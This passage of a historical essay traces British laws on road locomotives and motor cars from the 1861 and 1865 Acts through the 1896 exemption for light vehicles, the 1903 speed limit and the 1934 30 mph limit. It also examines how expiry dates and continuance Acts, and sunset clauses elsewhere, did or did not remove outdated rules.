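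There is no good evidence that railway or horse interests were behind the Act, and the people who promoted the bill wanted more engines on the roads. Those interests may still have privately encouraged the stricter clauses, particularly in the Lords. The opponents who can be identified were mostly landowners and magistrates. Maceroni had blamed the same classes, along with the coach proprietors, in 1836, and his complaint about the old tolls may be where the story about railway and horse interests began.

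### Why engine owners preferred fixed rules

Flexible powers are often recommended for regulating uncertain technologies, and Parliament tried one in 1861. Engine users came to dislike it so much that they accepted a slower speed limit and a larger crew to be rid of it. Contractors' work depended on moving from farm to farm, so they could plan around a fixed rule, even a strict one, much more easily than around an order that a neighbouring district might obtain at any time.

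The problem was partly how Parliament had designed the power. The Home Secretary could use it only to restrict engines further, and only in response to complaints. He could not relax the speed limit for a quiet machine or waive the crew rule for a small one. An official who could also loosen the rules, and who had to hear from users, might have served both farmers and riders better. The failure of the 1861 system is therefore evidence against letting officials only tighten rules, and much weaker evidence against delegated powers in general.

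The owners did not fully escape local discretion either. Grey and Ayrton had both wanted towns to keep some control, and Parliament agreed. Agnew notes that London, Cambridge, Dover, Stoke-upon-Trent and Bury St Edmunds all issued new orders before the end of 1865. One order allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning. Towns could still ban engines during the day, but no official could exempt a lighter or quieter vehicle from the crew of three, the walker or the 4 mph limit.

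## How a rule for steam engines came to govern motor cars

Motor cars fell under the 1865 Act because Parliament had applied very specific limits to a very broadly defined class of vehicles. That class dated from the *Locomotive Act 1861*, a section of which applied general road law to all locomotives "propelled by other than Animal Power", on the same terms as horse-drawn traffic. The section could cover a new machine with little harm, since it only treated the machine like a cart. In 1865 Parliament required vehicles in the same class to have a crew of three and a person walking ahead with a flag, and limited them to 4 mph.

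Those limits suited engines of up to fourteen tons. A contractor moving ploughing gear at walking pace could afford the wages of a third hand, but a two-seat car had no room for a third person. The car's driver also could not go faster than the person required to walk ahead, so repealing the 4 mph limit alone would have changed little.

According to Hansard, Lord Harris, who spoke for the Local Government Board in the House of Lords, said in April 1896 that the courts had applied the definition to any vehicle that neither a man's legs nor a horse moved. Even a mechanically driven tricycle needed three people in attendance. Judges could apply old wording to a machine while accepting that the drafters had not contemplated it, as Mr Justice Bigham did in *Cannan v Earl of Abingdon* (1900) when he held that a bicycle was a "carriage" for the purpose of a bridge toll. Motorists had little hope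 of relief from the courts, so Parliament would have to narrow the class of vehicles covered.

### Attempts at reform, 1871 to 1878

The Earl of Dunmore tried to abolish the flag in June 1871, six years after Parliament introduced it. His bill would also have cut the crew to two and raised the speed limits to 4 mph in towns and 8 mph in the country. According to Hansard, he called the man with the flag "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that might otherwise have passed quietly. He said the slow pace made matters worse because excess steam built up in the boiler and made a great noise when the crew let it off. The Earl of Morley agreed about the flag, and Captain Tyler of the Board of Trade had written a report that generally favoured the bill.

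The peers disagreed about what the engines did to the roads. Lord Kinnaird thought that their broad wheels rolled the surface flat, while the Earl of Kimberley had often heard complaints that they caused its "utter ruin". Engine owners paid for road repairs mainly through turnpike tolls, and the turnpike trusts were closing. The Lords sent the bill to a select committee that included the Earl of Carnarvon, who had opposed the 1865 bill. The new bill did not become law. Earl Grey had urged the House to let the existing Act lapse if the reform failed.

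In 1873 a Commons select committee recommended abolishing the flag and raising the speed limits. Elton Engineering Books' *Locomotives on Roads*, a bookseller's description of the committee's report, lists engine makers, surveyors, turnpike clerks and farmers among the witnesses. One of them, John Scott Russell, had run steam carriages in Scotland in the 1830s, so the committee did hear about passenger vehicles. The bookseller adds that none of the recommendations were accepted, though Parliament dropped the flag five years later.

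In 1877 Colonel Chaplin (not the Henry Chaplin who later carried the 1896 Act) introduced a bill based on the committee's work. According to Hansard, he argued that no law on machines improving so quickly could last forever without revision. He said the committee's evidence showed that the flag frightened horses "to a considerable extent", and that even hostile witnesses admitted horses soon got used to the engines. A critic replied that twelve of the fifteen witnesses had an interest in making or promoting the engines.

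Colonel Chaplin proposed replacing the flag with a red hatband, worn by the walker, with the word "Locomotive" on it in white letters. One member dismissed this as "mere playing", but the main objection was again the cost of maintaining the roads. One speaker knew of a road whose upkeep had risen from £23 to £119 a mile since an engine began using it, and the bill contained no means of making the engine's owner pay. George Sclater-Booth, the President of the Local Government Board, had prepared another bill. He wanted Parliament to deal with the highways first and create a uniform road authority, which could then regulate the engines. Chaplin withdrew his bill.

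Hardly anyone in these debates defended the flag requirement itself. It survived because changing it meant reopening the law on locomotives, and members would not do that until they settled who should pay for the roads once the tolls were gone.

Sclater-Booth covered both subjects in his highways bill of 1878, after two years of discussions with people who made and used engines. Hansard records his view that everyone agreed on getting rid of the flag, which "did more harm than good". Sir Julian Goldsmid said the flagman's duty at the time was "to frighten every horse that came near him".

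The bill that reached the Commons committee that July would have ended the requirement to walk in front as well. It kept three people with each engine but required the third only to help passing horses and carriages when necessary. Colonel Beaumont wanted to drop the third man altogether, arguing that he was "little more than a solemn farce" on most country roads and would probably ride on the engine anyway. Alexander Beresford Hope said the man should be ahead in a narrow lane to stop a carriage getting into trouble, because a man beside the engine would arrive too late. The committee kept the government's clause by 185 votes to 76.

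The Act nevertheless required a person to walk in front, so someone had reversed that decision before the bill became law. Under the July wording, a car would still have needed three people and been limited to 4 mph, but all three could have ridden in it.

In exchange for the end of the flag requirement, engine owners also had to accept new county licence fees and daily road closures. One member wanted to double the maximum fee to £20 because the cost of maintaining a road near Oswestry had risen from £26 to £500 a mile.

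This bargain did nothing for light vehicles, which had almost no advocates. One member had said in 1877 that he hoped to see "light passenger locomotives" running at nine or ten miles an hour. But the people negotiating with Sclater-Booth owned or built heavy engines, and a higher speed limit was worth much less to them than open roads and cheap licences.

### Local flags and the first motorists in court

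The local byelaws that kept the flag after 1878 could be stricter than the old national rule. West Sussex, for example, required one man with a red flag in front of the vehicle and another behind it, according to T. R. Nicholson's history of the period.

By the 1890s even ministers had the law wrong. According to Hansard, Henry Chaplin, who as President of the Local Government Board was responsible for changing it, told the Commons in June 1896 that the man walking in front of the vehicle had to wave a red flag. Harris had told the Lords much the same and put the distance at forty yards, a figure found in neither Act. Hansard also records the MP Dadabhai Naoroji mentioning the flag a year earlier, in a question contrasting Britain with Paris, where he said electric and petroleum vehicles ran freely.

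The first prosecutions of petrol-car drivers were for breaking other rules. In 1895 John Henry Knight built a car that weighed just under five hundredweight, less than a fiftieth of the weight of a fourteen-ton steam engine. That October the police stopped it in Farnham, Surrey, while his assistant was driving, and magistrates fined both men for using a locomotive without a licence.

Walter Arnold, who owned traction engines in Kent and had begun to import Benz cars, appeared before the magistrates three months later. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* recounts the case from a local newspaper. On 20 January 1896 a constable at Paddock Wood saw a Benz pass his cottage window at what he judged to be 8 mph, four times the limit for a village. When he caught up with it half an hour later, Arnold showed him an Inland Revenue licence for a four-wheeled carriage. The tax authorities were therefore treating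 the car as a carriage, while the constable called it a locomotive.

According to Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896*, an article on the fact-checking website, Arnold faced four summonses:

- He had fewer than three people in charge of the vehicle, and none walking ahead.
- The vehicle did not carry its owner's name and address.
- He had driven at more than 2 mph.
- He had no licence from Kent County Council.

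None of the summonses mentioned a flag, so the constable may have known the law better than the President of the Local Government Board.

Arnold's lawyer argued that the 1865 Act could not apply to a kind of vehicle that did not exist when Parliament passed it, and said the Local Government Board had admitted this. The magistrates convicted Arnold. According to a newspaper report quoted by the engineering institution IET, they answered that it was not for them "to inquire into future legislation". The fines and costs listed by Motor Sport total £4 6s., of which only 8s. was fines. The bench apparently saw little harm in what Arnold had done, but it had no power to exempt him.

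George Johnston, a Glasgow engineer, had bought a Panhard car that was due at Leith docks in October 1895. A horse towed it home because Johnston could not yet drive (Finlay 1995). On 4 January 1896 he drove it through the centre of Glasgow between four and five in the afternoon, along streets that were closed to locomotives from nine to five. He argued that his car was not a locomotive, but he lost. He paid 2s. 6d., according to Snopes, which quotes the Glasgow Herald's report of the case. The IET says that the court acquitted him, but gives no source.

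Both men sold cars and stood to gain from publicity about an absurd law, though it is unclear whether Arnold meant to be caught. The motoring press made use of the cases. The contents list in *The Autocar 1896/02/01* (Grace's Guide) includes reports of both and an article headed "What is a Locomotive?"

### The campaign of 1895 and 1896

In July 1895 Evelyn Ellis, a wealthy early motorist, drove a Panhard with a Daimler engine from Micheldever in Hampshire to Datchet, near Windsor. An MP told the Commons that the car had carried four people the 56 miles in five and a half hours, an average of about 10 mph and well over twice the legal limit. Ellis kept driving around England to provoke the authorities into prosecuting him, but they declined to act. The law was therefore a poor guide to whether a particular motorist would be prosecuted, which was a problem for anyone trying to sell cars.

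Ellis wanted to drive his own car freely, and he was a friend of Frederick Simms, whose business depended on Gottlieb Daimler's engines. Harry Lawson, a company promoter, had more money at stake than either. He bought the British rights to Daimler's patents in 1895 and launched the Daimler Motor Company the following year. The patents would earn him little as long as buyers could not lawfully drive faster than walking pace. In February 1896 Ellis gave the Prince of Wales a ride at the Imperial Institute in London, just before Lawson held a promotional gathering there for almost 1,700 people.

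Sir David Salomons, the mayor of Tunbridge Wells, seems to have had less to gain financially. He held a car exhibition in October 1895 and spent many hours advising officials on what the new law should contain. In December, he founded the Self-Propelled Traffic Association at a meeting attended by between 300 and 400 people (Grace's Guide, *Self-Propelled Traffic Association*). He said he wanted British motorists to have the same liberty as those abroad, and to improve the motor trade and employment (quoted in Grace's Guide, *D. Salomons*).

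The government was already trying to change the rules. In June 1895 George Shaw-Lefevre, Henry Chaplin's Liberal predecessor at the Local Government Board, introduced a single-clause bill to exempt carriages of up to two tons that did not haul anything. Hansard reports him calling the rules "totally inapplicable" to such vehicles. He had wanted a fuller bill, but the county councils asked for more time. The government fell soon afterwards and the bill lapsed.

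Chaplin took up the subject for the Conservatives. In June 1896 he told the Commons that England was "greatly behind other countries". Whether he was right depends on the industrial history. He expected the car to create a large trade, as the bicycle had, and to carry farm produce cheaply. He also said that foreigners held all the chief patents, but Lawson already controlled the British rights to Daimler's patents.

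Anthony Mundella, who chaired a committee on petroleum, supported Chaplin. He said Britain had handicapped itself by legislation too often and had fallen behind in electricity and the telephone as a result. He asked members to leave wheel width and speed out of the statute so that officials could adapt the rules as the invention developed.

Opponents mostly returned to the complaints of the 1870s. Arthur Humphreys-Owen warned of twelve-ton loads on country roads, with no licence fee to pay for the damage. Irish members worried about horse breeding. Charles Tanner passed on his cab driver's plea to vote against "those blessed autos", and said that a car cost £250 and would break down in a fortnight.

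The bill became law that August, fourteen months after Shaw-Lefevre introduced his. That was quick, given the change of government in between, and it weakens the idea that Parliament could not revise its own rules. Revision was difficult in the 1870s, when every proposal became entangled with the cost of roads. A better explanation for the lack of change between 1878 and 1895 is that almost nobody in Britain had a car, so almost nobody asked for it. But the Act itself may have helped to keep car ownership low, and a rule that makes a product nearly useless leaves few owners or makers to campaign against it. Much of the pressure for change eventually came from abroad, through cars that British visitors had seen in Paris and patents that Lawson had bought from Germany.

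### The new class of light vehicles

Chaplin's Act kept the broad definition of a locomotive but exempted motor vehicles below a set weight, which the law now treated as carriages. Vehicles at or above that weight were still locomotives and needed a crew of three and someone walking ahead.

Ministers had little evidence for where to set the weight limit. Both governments proposed two tons, the Lords doubled it to four, and Parliament settled on three. Harris admitted to the Lords that the two-ton figure meant "legislating somewhat in the dark", because Britain had no experience of such vehicles. He had tried to work it out from vehicles already in use. The heaviest wagon in ordinary use in London weighed about 2¼ tons and a horse omnibus 1¾, but the pair of horses added another 1½ tons. He had also heard that a two-ton limit would shut out electric omnibuses, which their makers were ready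 to put on the streets. In the Commons, Henry Hobhouse worried instead that a four-ton vehicle might carry another four or five tons, and he preferred to go back to two tons and begin with small experiments.

The Board knew little about how cars behaved on British roads, partly because the law it was replacing had kept cars off them. Harris hoped that manufacturers would experiment under the new Act and gradually supply the missing experience.

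Weight was a workable test because an inspector could measure it and because heavier vehicles did more damage to roads, which was the main complaint. The statute, as vLex reproduces it, excluded water, fuel and batteries from the calculation, which helped electric vehicles in particular.

The condition on smoke was less neutral. A light locomotive had to be "so constructed that no smoke or visible vapour is emitted", except from a temporary or accidental cause. Although worded as a performance standard, this was much easier for a petrol or electric car to meet than for a steam vehicle, whose exhaust is mostly water vapour. Harris had passed on one motorist's fear of being fined for a puff no bigger than a cigarette's, and had promised to consider an amendment if makers could show that the rule was impossible to meet. The exception for temporary causes, which was missing from the bill as he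 described it, partly addressed this concern.

Drivers of steam vehicles could still be prosecuted for smoke. Commercial Motor reported an appeal by the driver of a Foden steam wagon. Magistrates in Bury had fined him £2 under the 1878 Act after two policemen saw the wagon give off black smoke for several hundred yards. His defence relied on the exemption in the 1896 Act.

### A speed limit that officials could only lower

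The bill Harris introduced set no speed limit for light vehicles, only a general duty to drive carefully. A Commons committee then agreed almost unanimously to leave the matter to the Local Government Board. On 30 July 1896, two weeks before the bill became law, Hugh Luttrell proposed a limit of 14 mph. According to Hansard, he argued that the police judged "furious driving" largely by how hard a horse was working, which they could not do with a car.

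Several members then objected that 14 mph was too fast and asked for ten. Captain Bethell opposed putting any figure in the statute, because he expected the machines to become lighter and better. The Solicitor General proposed a compromise: 14 mph would be the maximum, and the Board could prescribe "any less speed". This satisfied those who feared fast cars and let the Board adjust the rules, but only to make them stricter, like the Home Secretary's power under the 1861 Act.

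Parliament's limit was low even for the time. A year earlier, Shaw-Lefevre had told the Commons that a petroleum carriage had averaged 15 mph, which was above the new limit, in a trial run between Paris and Bordeaux.

The Board issued its order on 9 November 1896, five days before the Act came into force. Motors and Motor-Driving's *The Motor Laws as They Exist*, a chapter in a motoring handbook of 1902, prints it in full. The limits varied with weight:

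| Unladen weight | Speed limit from November 1896 |
|---|---|
| Under 1½ tons | 12 mph |
| 1½ to 2 tons | 8 mph |
| Over 2 tons but under 3 | 5 mph |
| Under 3 tons, drawing another vehicle | 6 mph, or 5 mph if over 2 tons |
| 3 tons or more (1865 limits) | 4 mph; 2 mph in towns and villages |

Michael Flavin, an Irish member, had suggested splitting the difference between ten and fourteen miles an hour. The Board's top limit was twelve, though his suggestion may not have influenced it. The Board's scale removed most of the jump in the speed limit at three tons, but the required crew still rose at that weight from one competent person to three.

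The order also required two independent brakes and a speed that was "reasonable and proper" for the traffic. A driver still had to stop if someone with a restive horse raised a hand, much as in 1865.

The speed limits were to run for six months "and thereafter until we otherwise direct". The Board had evidently expected to review them, but they would continue if it did nothing. The handbook still listed them as current in 1902. The Board could have raised the limit for light cars back to 14 mph at any time, so the wording of the Act was not the only obstacle to a higher limit. An official who raises a limit may be blamed for the next accident, while few people will complain to that official about slow journeys.

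The Board could not allow speeds above 14 mph, so motorists had to wait until 1903 for Parliament to raise the limit to 20 mph. A serious argument for requiring a new statute is that a higher limit exposes everyone on the road to more danger, and members of Parliament could reasonably want to make that decision themselves. But the requirement also meant that the legal maximum stayed fixed for seven years while cars were changing quickly.

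Parliament did not draft every power this way. Section 9 of the same Act let the Board vary the 1878 rules on locomotive wheels "from time to time", so it could loosen them as well as tighten them. Members trusted officials to relax a rule about tyres but not one about speed, and they made the same choice in 1903. A notice in The Gazette (1912) shows the Board's power over speed working as before, with London County Council applying for a 10 mph limit on West Hill.

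Heavy engines stayed under the old law, and once cars were exempt, the campaigners of 1895 had no further reason to attack it. In February 1903 a driver at Aldershot was accused of driving a steam locomotive on a public road at more than 3 mph, when the 1865 Act allowed 2 mph. According to vLex's report of *Cooper v Hawkins*, he escaped liability only because the engine belonged to the Crown and he was driving it on Crown service.

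## Whether expiry dates removed outdated motor rules

The 2 mph limit that the driver at Aldershot faced in 1903 came from the Locomotives Act 1865, which would have lapsed if Parliament had not kept renewing it. The same was true of the Motor Car Act 1903 and the 30 mph limit for built-up areas introduced in 1934. Britain therefore tried sunset clauses in motor law long before anyone proposed them for AI. The expiry dates led to one serious official inquiry and gave critics a yearly chance to complain, but none of the three measures expired in Britain.

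### How the continuance Acts worked

Governments renewed temporary Acts that were about to lapse by listing them in the schedule of a single Expiring Laws Continuance Bill, usually late in the parliamentary session. The main clause of the 1912 bill, printed in Hansard, continued most of the listed Acts until the end of 1913, when they would "expire, unless further continued". The following year's bill moved the date again. Temporary amendments to a listed Act continued with it, even if the schedule did not mention them.

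Parliament kept track of these laws. Hansard records a 1902 order to print a register of temporary laws, a practice that went back to a select committee of 1866. But the procedure gave members little opportunity to examine any one of them. In July 1908 Harold Cox asked the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, whether the Commons could discuss including the Motor Car Act in that year's bill. According to Hansard, Asquith understood that members could not debate the merits of individual Acts at the second reading.

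At the committee stage, a member could move to strike an Act off the list. But a committee report quoted in Hansard in 1922 explained that members could not propose to amend a listed Act or make it permanent.

Parliament often found it unthinkable to let an Act expire, however bad it was. The Poor Rate Exemption Act 1840 stopped parishes from taxing people on the profits of their stock in trade to pay for poor relief. Parliament passed it for one year, then kept renewing it for 67 years. A member named Everett moved to drop it, arguing that it was too unjust for any government to dare make it permanent. Hansard's *Expiring Laws Continuance Bill* records George Younger's answer that removing this one statute could not overturn the whole system of local rates. Everett withdrew his motion after the government promised to deal with rating as a whole.

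Earlier in that debate, the opposition complained that no minister seemed to be in charge of the bill. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, replied that this was the usual practice. He had looked after the bill 25 years earlier, when he held one of the most junior posts in the government.

In October 1912 the list still held 36 Acts, four fewer than the year before. The Commons took the second reading late in the evening. According to Hansard, Timothy Healy called the bill "a kind of magazine into which all kinds of Bills are shot". He thought yearly renewal was useful for exceptional laws such as the Irish Arms Act, because it kept drawing attention to them, but not for measures that everybody approved of. Charles Masterman, the Treasury minister responsible, agreed that the system was unsatisfactory and blamed a shortage of parliamentary time.

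Six days later some members proposed renewing the Acts for only six months, so that the House would have to review them one by one in the next session. One speaker pointed out that yearly renewal was meant to let Parliament consider whether each Act still suited the times. The Commons rejected the proposal by 214 votes to 113. The vote was a poor measure of support for reviewing old laws, since one backer also wanted to stop the government spending time on "pernicious and useless legislation".

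In 1922 the Commons appointed a select committee to decide which Acts on the list could become permanent or be renewed for longer periods. According to the report quoted in Hansard that July, the system threatened members' rights more than it protected them, because experimental laws stayed in force without "suitable amendment or adequate discussion". The government introduced a bill to make some of the Acts permanent, repeal others and continue the rest.

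### The Locomotives Act 1865

By 1871, if not earlier, the 1865 Act needed renewal to stay in force. That year, Earl Grey urged the Lords to let it lapse if the Earl of Dunmore's reform bill failed. It was still temporary half a century later, when a schedule in the Irish Statute Book's *Expiring Laws Continuance Act, 1922* (1922) listed "The whole Act" among the laws to be continued. Hansard's index links it to debates on expiring laws in 1897, 1902, 1912 and 1922.

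Earl Grey's suggestion was the closest anyone came to using the expiry date against the flag rule. The reform bill failed, but Parliament renewed the old Act. Letting it lapse would have been risky for engine owners, because the rules that a temporary Act had replaced came back only if Parliament had meant to set them aside for a time. If the 1861 rules had come back, owners would have regained a 10 mph limit and a crew of two, but also the Home Secretary's daytime bans. If they had not, the country would have had no national speed limit for engines.

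Reformers removed the worst parts of the Act through ordinary legislation. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in England in 1878 and exempted light vehicles in 1896, both times through a new bill that a minister had prepared. The expiry date played no visible part in either change.

By 1912 the Act had become a patchwork. Watson Rutherford, a Liverpool member, used it as his main example in what he called his eighth annual protest against the continuance system. He told the Commons that Parliament had amended the Act six times, that a law about Irish roads had incidentally repealed one of its sections, and that the public could not know what the law on road locomotives was. The expiry date did not cause this confusion, since a permanent Act can become just as confused. But yearly renewal was supposed to give Parliament a reason to clear it up, and Hansard shows that Parliament was asked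 to renew the Act once more in what Rutherford called its "mutilated, altered, and improved condition".

The Irish Free State inherited the list when it became independent in December 1922. A minister asked the Dáil, its lower house, to continue the Locomotives Act, the Motor Car Act and many other laws. In the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate* (1922), the minister told members that nothing on the list was controversial. Britain had mostly renewed these laws "as a matter of course", and letting them lapse would cause "a certain amount of dislocation". Many were due to expire on 31 December, so the Dáil had less than a fortnight to pass the bill. The resulting Act also revived some laws that had already expired and validated what officials had done under them since, so passing an expiry date did not always end a law permanently.

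Two years later, the new state could have dropped the 1865 Act, but the Irish Statute Book's *Expiring Laws Act, 1924* (1924) made "The whole Act" permanent. The schedule names the Acts of 1896 and 1911 as amendments, but not the 1878 Act that removed the flag rule in England. Unless the 1911 Act had addressed the flag rule, the law may still have required a red flag for heavy engines in Ireland, 59 years after Parliament introduced it.

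In Britain the 4 mph limit for the heaviest engines lasted until 1930. A rule with an expiry date had survived for 65 years.

### The Royal Commission on Motor Cars

The Motor Car Act 1903 is a fairer test of a sunset clause, because the government organised a review before the Act was due to lapse. The Act was set to last three years from January 1904. In 1905 the government appointed a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, to examine how the motor laws were working. Its terms of reference, printed in The Gazette, also covered foreign practice, possible amendments and damage to the roads. Earl Russell, a peer who spoke for motorists, later told the Lords that the Commission's purpose was to advise on what should replace the Act when it expired, so the expiry date had helped to prompt a review.

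The first renewal of the Act was sensible because the Commission had started work only in September 1905, which left too little time to legislate. In March 1906 Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a leading motorist and former MP whom the Automobile Club's chairman had called a traitor, asked the government to continue the Act for a year. According to Hansard, he thought Parliament had passed the Act "somewhat in a hurry" and did not want to repeat the mistake. Earl Carrington agreed for the government and hoped to have a new bill ready within the twelve months.

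The Commission reported that July. The Spectator (1906) summarised its main recommendations:

- Parliament should abolish the general limit of 20 mph.
- Local authorities should set limits of 12 mph in towns and villages and at dangerous corners and steep hills, and mark them with signs.
- Cars over two tons without resilient tyres should keep to 5 mph.
- Motorists should pay higher taxes, and the government should spend the money on the roads.
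- Drivers who were drunk, and owners who abetted their drivers' offences, should face penalties.

Two commissioners opposed abolishing the general speed limit. The Spectator names them as Edward Henry, head of London's Metropolitan Police, and Horace Monro of the Local Government Board. Both worked for bodies that had to carry out the law, so ministers could not easily dismiss their objection.

The commissioners also suspected that some police forces used speed traps in the countryside to raise money rather than to protect people in towns. Russell gave the Lords examples in July 1907. Constables hid in hedges and ditches beside the most open roads, he said, while motorists drove through villages however they liked. East Sussex had bought an electric timing device that had "earned its original cost many times over". Neither Russell nor Montagu, who compared the traps to highwaymen, was neutral.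 But The Spectator, which wanted severe penalties for reckless driving, also thought the police would do better to watch dangerous places.

Russell's deeper objection was that driving at more than 20 mph was an offence everywhere, whether or not it endangered anyone. The Act already had an offence of reckless, negligent or dangerous driving, which directly addressed the harm. According to Hansard, the Lords had approved the original bill without a speed limit, and the Commons had added one.

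### Why the 1903 Act kept being renewed

In October 1906 a member asked about the many fatal accidents involving motor vehicles. According to Hansard, John Burns, the President of the Local Government Board, replied that he was considering the Commission's report but did not intend to propose legislation. By the following summer the government had decided to put the Act on the list again.

Lord Allendale defended this decision in the Lords. He said that the government had no parliamentary time for a bill and that the commissioners had disagreed about the speed limit. He also thought it would be rash to assume that the motor car was fully developed, and that waiting would make a lasting settlement more likely. Uncertainty about a new machine is a standard reason for giving a law an expiry date, but Allendale used it as a reason to leave the law unchanged after that date had passed.

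Some motorists had also lost their enthusiasm for reform. Montagu expected the Commons to raise the speed limit to 25 or 30 mph at best, and to increase penalties heavily in return. He reported that many people preferred to leave the law alone. Russell warned that the government might go on renewing a temporary Act "until it becomes permanent". Allendale assured him that ministers would not keep renewing it indefinitely, but Hansard records no deadline.

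The government did act on the recommendation that raised money. Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions* describes the graduated duty that David Lloyd George, the Chancellor, introduced in his 1909 Budget. Owners paid from two guineas a year for the least powerful cars to forty for the most powerful, plus a tax of 3d. on each gallon of petrol. Russell had feared this two years earlier, when he asked ministers not to adopt the Commission's taxes without its other proposals.

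Meanwhile the 20 mph limit stayed in force. In 1926 the police summoned 243 people after a speed trap on the Great West Road, a new road out of London that was 50 feet wide at that point. Commercial Motor's *Great West Road Police Trap* reports 139 convictions for exceeding the limit, 11 for driving at a dangerous speed and 93 cases still unheard. The figures fit Russell's complaint that the limit mainly caught drivers who were endangering nobody. They do not prove it, because most defendants faced the two charges as alternatives, and a court that convicted someone of exceeding the limit did not need to decide whether the speed was dangerous.

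In 1929 the Royal Commission on Transport recommended removing the speed limit for cars and motorcycles with pneumatic tyres on all wheels, according to *Drastic Motor Law Changes* (1929), a newspaper account of its first report. The Evening Post's *Road Law* (1929) described the existing limit as "disregarded". Parliament abolished it in the Road Traffic Act 1930, twenty-four years after the first commission gave much the same advice. Reform again came through a new statute rather than a refusal to renew the old one.

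### What would have lapsed in 1906

The 20 mph limit was only one part of the 1903 Act. If Parliament had let the Act expire at the end of 1906, the country would also have lost number plates, driving licences and the courts' power to suspend a licence. It would have lost the Act's offence of reckless driving and its duty to stop after an accident and give a name and address. The police would have had to rely on older, vaguer offences, and would have found it much harder to trace a driver who did not stop.

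Motorists who wanted the 20 mph limit abolished could not be sure that letting the 1903 Act lapse would help. According to its long title in vLex, the Act was passed "to amend the Locomotives on Highways Act, 1896", and the 1896 Act would have remained in force. If the 1896 Act's speed section had revived, the maximum would have fallen from 20 mph to 14, and the Local Government Board's old order might have lowered it to 12. If the section had not revived, cars would have had no general speed limit.

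Political scientists use the term *reversion point* for the law that applies when a legislature does nothing. In 1906, almost nobody wanted the reversion point. People who disliked cars would have lost number plates, and drivers would have risked a 12 mph limit. Both groups preferred renewing the Act to letting it lapse, even if neither liked it, so the expiry date put very little pressure on the government to produce a better law.

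After the war, the Irish Statute Book's *Roads Act, 1920* (1920) repealed the registration section of the 1903 Act and replaced it with its own rules. A lapse of the 1903 Act would no longer have removed number plates, but driving licences and the offence of reckless driving still depended on renewal. If Parliament had given the speed limit its own expiry date in 1903, members could have let it lapse without losing anything else.

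### The 30 mph limit and road deaths

Parliament came close to that design in 1934, when it created a 30 mph limit for built-up areas. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* (1934) reports that the Minister of Transport, Oliver Stanley, acknowledged to the Commons that the limit was an experiment. He had arranged for it to end on a set date, by which time he hoped the minister of the day would have "solid facts to justify its continuance". If the limit had lapsed, drivers would have kept their licences and cars their number plates, but ordinary cars would again have had no general speed limit.

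The limit was also easier to adjust than earlier ones. It applied to roads with street lighting, but the authorities could exempt a lit road or add an unlit one, and a council could apply for its own special limit. Under the Acts of 1861 and 1896, officials could only tighten speed rules. Critics still thought a single number was too crude. Colonel Moore-Brabazon called 30 mph absurd because it was too fast for some areas and too slow for others, and Isaac Foot wanted 10 mph in exceptionally dangerous places. The Commons voted by 187 to 30 to keep the limit.

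The temporary rule took effect in March 1935. Parliament renewed it repeatedly for 21 years, then made it permanent in the Road Traffic Act 1956. The UK Parliament's *Expiring Laws Continuance Act, 1955* (1955) confirms that the continuance system was still running shortly before that.

Stanley had said that he expected the limit to reduce accidents. The Department for Transport's historical series gives the number of people killed on the roads of Great Britain in the years around the change:

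| Year | Road deaths | General speed limit for ordinary cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 7,305 | 20 mph |
| 1931 | 6,691 | None |
| 1932 | 6,667 | None |
| 1933 | 7,202 | None |
| 1934 | 7,343 | None |
| 1935 | 6,502 | 30 mph in built-up areas from March |
| 1936 | 6,561 | 30 mph in built-up areas |

Deaths fell by 841, or about 11 per cent, between 1934 and 1935. This is weaker evidence for the 30 mph limit than it seems, because deaths also fell by 614, or about 8 per cent, in the first year after Parliament abolished the 20 mph limit. Anyone who credits the whole of the later fall to the new limit would have to explain why deaths also fell after Parliament removed the old one.

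Other things changed at the same times. The 1930 Act required drivers to insure against injuring other people, and the government published the first Highway Code in 1931, during an economic slump. In 1935 new drivers began having to take a test, and towns were introducing pedestrian crossings, which Stanley had begun trying out the previous summer. The national totals also include country roads, where the 30 mph limit did not apply. A better test would compare deaths in built-up areas with deaths elsewhere, before and after March 1935.

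Abolishing the 20 mph limit did not cause an immediate rise in deaths, which weakens John Q's use of the abolition as an example of deregulation that killed people. But the old limit had not kept the roads safe either, since 1930 was one of the two worst years in the table. In 1936, deaths were still about 800 below the 1934 level, although there were more vehicles on the roads. Some of the new safety measures were probably working, plausibly by lowering speeds in towns.

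### Sunset clauses outside motor law

American states tried expiry dates on a much larger scale in the 1970s. A typical state sunset law closes an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature reviews it and votes to keep it. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976. In *Sunset*, a survey of the states' experience, Richard Kearney (1990) found that 36 states had adopted one by 1981, but that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and more often changed how agencies worked than closed them.

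As in Britain, the expiry date led to an inquiry more reliably than it ended the law or agency. But the state reviews often also produced a bill to amend the agency's powers, whereas the British continuance Acts could only extend the existing law. In 1906 the government had a full set of proposed amendments from the Royal Commission, but the yearly bill could not enact them.

Expiry dates do sometimes end laws. In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. To keep the ban, its supporters had to win a contested vote on that subject alone, which supporters of the 20 mph limit never had to do after 1903. But the ban lapsed more because of the balance of political power in 2004 than because of any agreed finding that it had failed, so an expiry date canend a useful law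 as easily as a useless one.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a long debate and two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The need for renewal did keep attention on these exceptional powers, as Healy had hoped in 1912 that it would, but most of them survived.

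Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best theoretical case for expiry dates. A legislature that knows little about a problem can act now, learn from the results and decide later with better information. This works only if someone collects that information and the legislature then has a real decision to make. The Royal Commission collected the information on the 1903 Act, but Parliament had no real decision to make because ministers could renew it in a list of dozens of Acts without answering the Commission's report.

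Making a lapse more likely also has a drawback. Texas gives each agency its own expiry date and has a permanent commission to carry out the reviews, so legislators there face a real decision. In 2017 they used the threat of a lapse as leverage in an unrelated political dispute and failed to pass a routine bill extending several agencies, including the board that licenses the state's doctors. The governor had to call a special session to save them.

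## Whether the rules held back the British motor industry

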